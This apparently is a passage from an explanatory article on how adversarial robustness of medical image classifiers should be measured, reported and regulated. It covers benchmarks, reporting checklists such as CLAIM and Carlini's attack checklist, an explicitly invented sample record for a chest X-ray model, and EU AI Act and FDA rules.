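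Suppose a network reads each of 1,000 scans correctly under 99% of random changes, but for every scan an attacker can find a permitted change that makes the network misread it. Its probabilistic robustness is 99% and its robust accuracy is 0%. A second network reads 700 of the scans correctly under every permitted change and always misreads the other 300, so it scores 70% on both measures. A hospital that expects only accidental noise would prefer the first network, while an insurer worried about fraud would prefer the second.

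Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that the average suits medicine better because it reflects conditions that occur in practice. The average also allows for the risk that always remains, so a hospital can ask whether that risk is acceptable. The 99% network would misread about 500 of 50,000 scans a year, which a hospital can compare with its radiologists' error rate.

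The average is also easier to reproduce. Unlike robust accuracy, it doesn't require a search for adversarial examples, so gradient masking cannot inflate it and a better attack cannot lower it. Two laboratories that each test 1,000 random changes per scan should agree on each scan to within a few percentage points, if they draw the changes from the same distribution.

That condition is the measure's main weakness. The score can change with the kind of noise the tester chooses, and a network may score well on average over common conditions but fail on one scanner.

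The medical evidence for the average-case measure is still thin. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested only two networks, both on PathMNIST. ResNet-18 scored 90.68% on unaltered images, 66.03% with defocus and 40.20% with motion blur. These drops are useful warnings, but the article does not give the strength of any disturbance, so another laboratory could not recreate the disturbances from the text. The researchers also ran no adversarial attacks, so their results cannot show whether average and worst-case scores would rank the networks differently.

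In a larger comparison on everyday images, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 networks on seven datasets for *PRBench*. They found that adversarial training usually improved both worst-case and average robustness, often more than methods designed for average robustness, although the latter kept higher accuracy on unaltered images. If the same holds for medical images, researchers would not have to choose between the two kinds of robustness in training, but they would still need to report both scores.

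### What a medical benchmark would have to fix

A shared medical benchmark would need to test models as reliably as RobustBench does and, like MedPerf, offer access to data from varied patients. Several of the necessary parts already exist, but in separate projects.

| What to fix | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-level splits | Official test sets for large collections such as ChestX-ray14 | Fixed patient lists for smaller collections such as Messidor |
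| Preprocessing | Ready-made small images in MedMNIST | One agreed window, scale and resolution for full-size scans |
| Budgets | RobustBench's budgets for photographs | Budgets in scanner units that radiologists have checked |
| Attack losses | AutoAttack for tasks with four or more classes | Standard attacks for two classes, several findings and segmentation |
| Checkpoints | RobustBench's collection, and separate medical releases by Bortsova, Malik and Xu and their colleagues | One medical collection that loads every model the same way |
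| Adaptive tests | RobustBench's column for outside attacks, and the public code of Yao and colleagues for evading detectors | People who keep attacking new medical defences |

Splitting by patient matters because a network can score well by recognising a person whose images are in both the training and test sets. In transfer tests, the attacker's substitute model also needs its own training patients. The test sets must include enough patients with each diagnosis to distinguish good models from those that always give the same answer.

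Setting the budgets would take the most medical work. Radiologists could read original and altered scans in random order, without knowing which were which, and see some originals twice. If their diagnoses changed on 5% of the repeated originals and 6% of the scans altered at 2/255, that budget would be acceptable. If their diagnoses changed on 20% of the scans altered at 8/255, the attack would probably be changing the evidence itself. The limit would differ between a fracture and an enlarged heart, so a single budget would not work for all of medicine.

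The organisers would have to define a successful attack before choosing a loss. For chest X-rays with several findings, they would have to decide which misses count. For segmentation, they could run attacks with several losses and keep the lowest Dice score for each scan, much as AutoAttack keeps the worst result for each image.

Hospitals may resist releasing trained networks, since a network can reveal whether a particular patient's scan was in its training data. Croce and colleagues measured this leak on RobustBench's networks and found that it depended mainly on how much better a network did on its training images than on new ones. Some robust networks leaked less than an ordinary one. A medical model collection could run the same check before accepting a network. It could also follow RobustBench's rule that teams must give the organisers the network but need not publish it, although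 outside attackers could not then test it.

Adaptive testing takes continuing work because each new defence may need to be tested with its own attack. RobustBench relies partly on volunteers, and far fewer people work on attacks against medical models. A medical benchmark might have to pay testers, or require each team that enters a defence to attack another team's.

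## Reporting checklists and medical device rules

A shared medical benchmark would take money and years of work, but journals can already ask authors to report more, and many use checklists of the details a paper should contain. Regulators can also demand test results that never reach a journal. The main medical checklists and the European and American device rules all touch on robustness, but none sets a perturbation budget.

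### What the medical checklists cover

The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) is the closest fit for most of the studies discussed so far. Its current version (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) has 44 items. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each one and add a page number or a reason.

Item 30 covers robustness in one sentence: "Analyze the robustness or sensitivity of the model to various assumptions or initial conditions." A team could satisfy it by retraining its network with three random seeds, and no item mentions an attacker.

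Other CLAIM items would still help a reader check an attack result. Item 9 covers normalisation, resizing and window settings, which are needed to convert a budget of 8/255 into scanner units. Under item 20, no patient's images should appear in both the training and test sets. Item 39 covers a table of predicted against actual diagnoses, which would show whether a network such as Dong's MART model labels nearly every eye as diseased. Under item 43, authors state where readers can get the software, trained model and data, and should deposit all their code in a public repository.

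*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome, and has 27 items with 52 subitems. Item 18e concerns the study data, item 18f the analysis code, and item 22 the model itself, in a form that lets outsiders run it on new patients. Lee and colleagues found that code alone is not enough when they looked for usable models. However, authors can satisfy item 18f by writing that the code is unavailable, because the item only requires "details of the availability".

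The TRIPOD+AI items closest to robustness cover differences in performance between hospitals, if researchers examined them, and the handling of poor or missing input data, but not deliberate attacks.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of how accurately an AI system detects a disease. It dates from September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It adds to or changes 18 items of an older checklist, mainly on datasets, the AI system and its evaluation, and fairness. Authors who follow it also report whether their datasets and code are public. Its developers do not include deliberate attacks among the subjects they highlight.

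*AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer*, one of the first papers to declare that it follows STARD-AI, uses the word "robustness" loosely. The model was tested on 50 patients. According to the paper's compliance statement, the researchers assessed robustness with 1,000 bootstrap samples, which redraw the patients at random, and with "MC perturbation", presumably random changes to the data. Both methods measure how stable the result is under chance variation, which is little evidence of how the model would perform under attack.

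*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a broader guideline for developing and using medical AI, not a checklist for papers. It sets out 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on, under headings that include robustness. The robustness recommendations concern variation in real-world data. The contentious points in the third round of consultation included whether developers must systematically test their tools against adversarial attacks. Rewording resolved several of these disputes.

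### The checklist written for attacks

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a 25-entry checklist for papers that propose a defence. The nine entries in this table address flaws that can completely invalidate a robustness claim.

| Entry | What authors should do | Nearest medical item |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Think about the evaluation instead of following the list mechanically | None |
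| Threat model | State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and justify the budget | None |
| Adaptive attacks | Attack the complete defence, with a suitable loss | None |
| Release | Publish weights, code, an installation guide and a one-line script | CLAIM 43, TRIPOD+AI 18f and 22 |
| Clean accuracy | Report accuracy without an attack | CLAIM 37, TRIPOD+AI 23a |
| Sanity tests | Check that many steps beat one, that a larger budget does more harm, and that a very large one reduces accuracy to guessing | None |
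| Budget curve | Plot attack success against budget until it reaches 100% | None |
| Comparison of attacks | Check, image by image, that adaptive attacks beat query attacks, transfer attacks and random noise | None |
| Attack settings | Report every setting | None (CLAIM 25 covers training settings) |

Only two of the nine have a medical counterpart. An author could therefore complete CLAIM and TRIPOD+AI carefully and still leave out what another laboratory needs to repeat an attack.

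Another nine entries cover common pitfalls. Medical studies have met most of them.

| Entry | What to check | Where it matters in medical work |
|---|---|---|
| Varied attacks | The attacks are not near-copies of one another | Ma and colleagues used PGD and BIM, which differ only in the starting point |
| Attacks without gradients | At least one uses only outputs, and one only the final label | A final label is all that many clinical programs return |
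| Transfer | The substitute resembles the target as closely as possible | Bortsova and colleagues measured how much resemblance matters |
| Random parts | The attack averages over the randomness | SafeMed-R1 includes a smoothing step with random noise |
| Steps without a useful gradient | The attack replaces them with a smooth approximation | Software may round pixel values before the network sees them |
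| Convergence | Doubling the number of steps does not raise success | Ghamizi and colleagues suspected that 25 steps were too few |
| Tuning | Authors explore the settings and report those they chose | Pal and colleagues give no budget or step count for the rival attacks |
| Earlier work | Authors try attacks that beat similar defences | Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try the attacks that beat an earlier noise detector |
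| Other changes | Rotation, shifts, noise and common corruptions | Mouton and colleagues added noise, blur and altered contrast |

The remaining seven apply less often. Authors should consider mathematical guarantees, try at least 10,000 random changes per image, and state whether each attack is targeted. They should remove parts of the defence to see which ones help, test any new attack on defences already known to be broken, and state whether a defence works only on images.

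The last of the seven asks for the worst-case scoring that AutoAttack uses. If c(a, x) is 1 when the model still reads image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise, the robust accuracy over N images should be

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_{a} c(a,x) \quad \text{rather than} \quad \min_{a} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} c(a,x)$$

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans correctly. One attack makes it misread 300 of them, and a second attack makes it misread a different 300. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but 40% if the attacker can choose between them for each scan.

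Carlini and colleagues call their checklist entries "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would pass every check, and they note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences of the time, did not pass them all.

### Whether checklists change what authors report

In *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), the researchers filled in the attack checklist for their own defence, and their answers have gaps. Under "state a precise threat model", they list things the defence does not use, such as a detector or masked gradients, and say that the model has no information about the attack method. They do not give the attacker's goal, knowledge or budget. The appendix is meant to cover each of the severe flaws, yet it has no entry for releasing code and weights. The researchers did run varied attacks, including one designed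 for this defence, so the answers are useful, but a reader still has to judge them.

The same problem affects medical checklists. Burak Kocak, Ali Keles and Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli audited papers that cited CLAIM, and the European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises their results. Seventy papers (59%) mentioned following CLAIM without giving any proof. Where authors had declared individual items, an average of 81% of the declarations were valid, ranging from 57% to 93% by item.

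Other audits scored papers directly, whether or not their authors had used a checklist.

- *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 papers on brain tumours from 2018 to 2021. They reported an average of 20 of CLAIM's 42 original items.
- *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI for inflammation around dental implants, found an average of 73.3%. Few of the studies reported robustness analyses or margins of error, and none tested a model on outside data.
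- *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* reviewed 34 studies. None mentioned following TRIPOD, and five published their analysis code.
- *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* used CONSORT-AI, a checklist for clinical trials. Nearly every report (98.65%) stated the AI system's intended use in its title or abstract, but none described how the researchers handled poor-quality input data.

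None of these results shows the effect of using a checklist. The implant studies scored higher than the brain tumour studies, but they come from a different field and were scored by different reviewers. CLAIM also appeared in March 2020, too late for some of the brain tumour papers to use. A better test would compare papers from one journal before and after the journal made a checklist compulsory, with scorers who did not know when each paper was published.

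McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, write that evidence suggests reporting guidelines can make papers more complete, especially when researchers know them well. That evidence comes from medical research in general. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage authors and that its effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

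A more basic objection is that a checklist does not verify anything. Collins and colleagues agree. They write that their checklist "is not a quality appraisal tool" and point readers to a separate tool for judging bias. An editor can confirm that a paper reports robust accuracy with an interval, but this does not show whether the attack worked. Still, a completed entry gives outsiders something to test. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often impossible to refute, because its authors can reply that a successful attack was outside the claim's scope.

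### A sample record for a chest X-ray model

The table combines these checklists into one record for an invented network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). All the numbers are invented, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| Field | Entry | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DenseNet-121, adversarially trained at 2/255, with a median filter that smooths each image first | CLAIM 22 |
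| Threat model | A hospital insider can alter files between the scanner and the model, knows the weights, code and filter, and wants the opposite answer | Attack checklist |
| Preprocessing | Stored values from 500 to 3,050 become 0 to 1; averaging shrinks 2,560 × 2,560 pixels to 512 × 512 | CLAIM 9 |
| Budget | 20 stored grey levels per pixel of the full-size file, or 2/255 after scaling | Attack checklist |
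| Check on the budget | Radiologists' diagnoses changed on 8 of 200 altered X-rays and 7 of 200 unaltered repeats, in random order | Attack checklist, in part |
| Test patients | 2,000 patients, one X-ray each, from two hospitals that supplied no training images; 400 have a pneumothorax | CLAIM 20, 21 and 33 |
| Clean results | Finds 352 of 400 collapsed lungs, 88.0% (84.8–91.2); clears 1,488 of 1,600 others, 93.0% (91.7–94.3) | CLAIM 38, TRIPOD+AI 23a |
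| Standard attacks | AutoPGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps, five restarts; Square Attack, 5,000 queries; transfer from a ResNet-50 trained on public X-rays | Attack checklist |
| Adaptive attack | 1,000 PGD steps of one grey level through the whole system; an averaging filter replaces the median filter in the gradient calculation | Attack checklist |
| Results under attack | Finds 212 of 400, 53.0% (48.1–57.9); clears 1,088 of 1,600, 68.0% (65.7–70.3); worst attack on each image | CLAIM 29, attack checklist |
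| Collapsed lungs found, by attack | AutoPGD 57.0%, Square 78.0%, transfer 81.0%, adaptive 54.0%, random noise 87.5% | Attack checklist |
| Collapsed lungs found, by budget | 88% at 0, 71% at 1/255, 53% at 2/255, 22% at 4/255, 3% at 8/255, 0% at 32/255 | Attack checklist |
| Convergence | Doubling the adaptive attack's steps fooled one more X-ray | Attack checklist |
| Retraining | Three more training runs found 50.5%, 52.5% and 55.0% under attack | CLAIM 30 |
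| Release | Weights with a file hash; training, attack and scoring code; list of test images; images on application to the hospitals | CLAIM 43, TRIPOD+AI 18e, 18f and 22, attack checklist |

The record gives the budget in stored grey levels because ordinary X-ray files have no common unit like the Hounsfield scale for CT. The window is 2,550 levels wide, so 2/255 of it is 20 levels.

Separating the two kinds of error matters because the insider might want to hide a collapsed lung or fake one. A single robust accuracy would be 65%, which is lower than the 80% from always answering "no pneumothorax". It would not show that the network still finds some collapsed lungs.

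A rival model that found 56% under attack would not be clearly better, because the 53.0% has a margin of error of about five points and results vary between training runs.

The record would fit on a page or two, and most of its entries come from tests that a careful team would run anyway. It cannot prove that the adaptive attack was good, but if the release row is accurate, a reader who doubts the attack can download the weights and try another.

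### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Most software that helps diagnose disease falls into this category.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Manufacturers must declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

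The article treats robustness and deliberate attacks separately. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Attacks fall under cybersecurity, where the article names adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err) and poisoned training data. Manufacturers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks.

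Article 15 goes further than any of the medical checklists because it obliges manufacturers to consider adversarial examples. But it sets no budget, attack or pass mark, which leaves manufacturers to argue what is appropriate. The company behind the sample X-ray model could cite its 53%, while a rival could argue that its own model needs no such test because hospital access controls make the attack so unlikely.

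The duty does not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, including medical devices, from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The new date for other high-risk systems is December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Systems on the market before the duties begin are covered only if their design changes significantly.

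Article 15 might also stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the medical device rules that would move those rules to a part of the Act's annex where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. If lawmakers adopt this change, any duty to test against adversarial examples would have to come through the device rules. Those rules already require software makers to follow the state of the art in information security, but they do not mention adversarial examples.

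### What the FDA has published

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the subject in two guidance documents. They are not legally binding, but companies use FDA guidance to decide what evidence to submit.

*Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* is final FDA guidance, issued in September 2023 and revised since. It covers devices in general and recommends threat modelling, vulnerability testing and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system. It does not prescribe a test with adversarial examples. The guidance is backed by a law, in force since 2023, that requires makers of connected devices to submit a plan for handling security vulnerabilities and a list of their software components.

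*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the FDA published as a draft in January 2025, describes threats including data poisoning, model theft and "model evasion", in which someone crafts or alters inputs to make a model answer wrongly. For testing, it refers to methods such as penetration testing and fuzz testing, in which software sends a program large numbers of malformed inputs.

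Fuzz testing uses malformed files to find crashes and missing input checks, but these files differ greatly from the ordinary-looking X-rays an attacker would submit. Randomly changing a valid X-ray doesn't substitute for an attack either. A company could therefore run the named tests and still not know its model's robust accuracy.

Under another FDA guidance, final since December 2024, a company can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI model, such as retraining it on new images. Because retraining can change robust accuracy, the company would need to repeat the attack on every new set of weights.

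### Standards that could name a test

Technical standards could supply the detail that the laws omit. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. A standard becomes harmonised when a European standards body writes it at the Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited the lateness of these standards as a main reason. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting standards on robustness and cybersecurity, so no harmonised standard under the Act yet specified an attack, a budget or a pass mark. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests that lawmakers knew such tests were missing.

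Existing international standards mostly describe how to organise robustness and security work. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers using mathematical proofs to assess a neural network's robustness, and IEC 81001-5-1 covers security during health software development, including penetration testing. Neither sets a perturbation budget (ε) for medical images, so a manufacturer could follow both and choose its own.

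One standard for all devices would probably fail, for the same reason a single benchmark budget would. A shared standard could instead require reports to include the perturbation budget in scanner units, the attack settings, the results without an attack, and evidence that radiologists still agree with the original diagnosis. Separate standards for each use could then set the pass mark.

### What outsiders can see

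Regulators may receive much evidence that the public never sees. In Europe, manufacturers give their technical documentation, including test reports and security measures, to the assessing body and the authorities, which must protect confidential information. The AI Act will require instructions for use to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested. These instructions go to the hospital using the device, and the Act does not require medical device manufacturers to publish them. The Act's public database mainly covers other high-risk uses, such as hiring. The device rules require a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, which leaves out most imaging software.

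In the United States, the FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices and, for many of them, a summary of the evidence. These summaries can give little detail even about ordinary accuracy. *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*, examined the public documents for 130 devices. The documents gave no test sample size for 59 devices and reported no evaluation at more than one site for 93. Companies are not required to include robust accuracy or ε in these summaries.

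Companies can argue that publishing more would help attackers. Bortsova and colleagues similarly advised against naming a product's design or training data. Carlini and colleagues accept some secrecy if the defender can easily replace the secret after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. An encryption key can meet both conditions, but a network's design fails the first because replacing it means training a new model and perhaps seeking approval again.

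A company could publish its test conditions and results without revealing the model's weights. It could release every row of the sample record except the last and give the model itself only to a trusted tester. Hospitals can make such a record a condition of purchase without waiting for a law.
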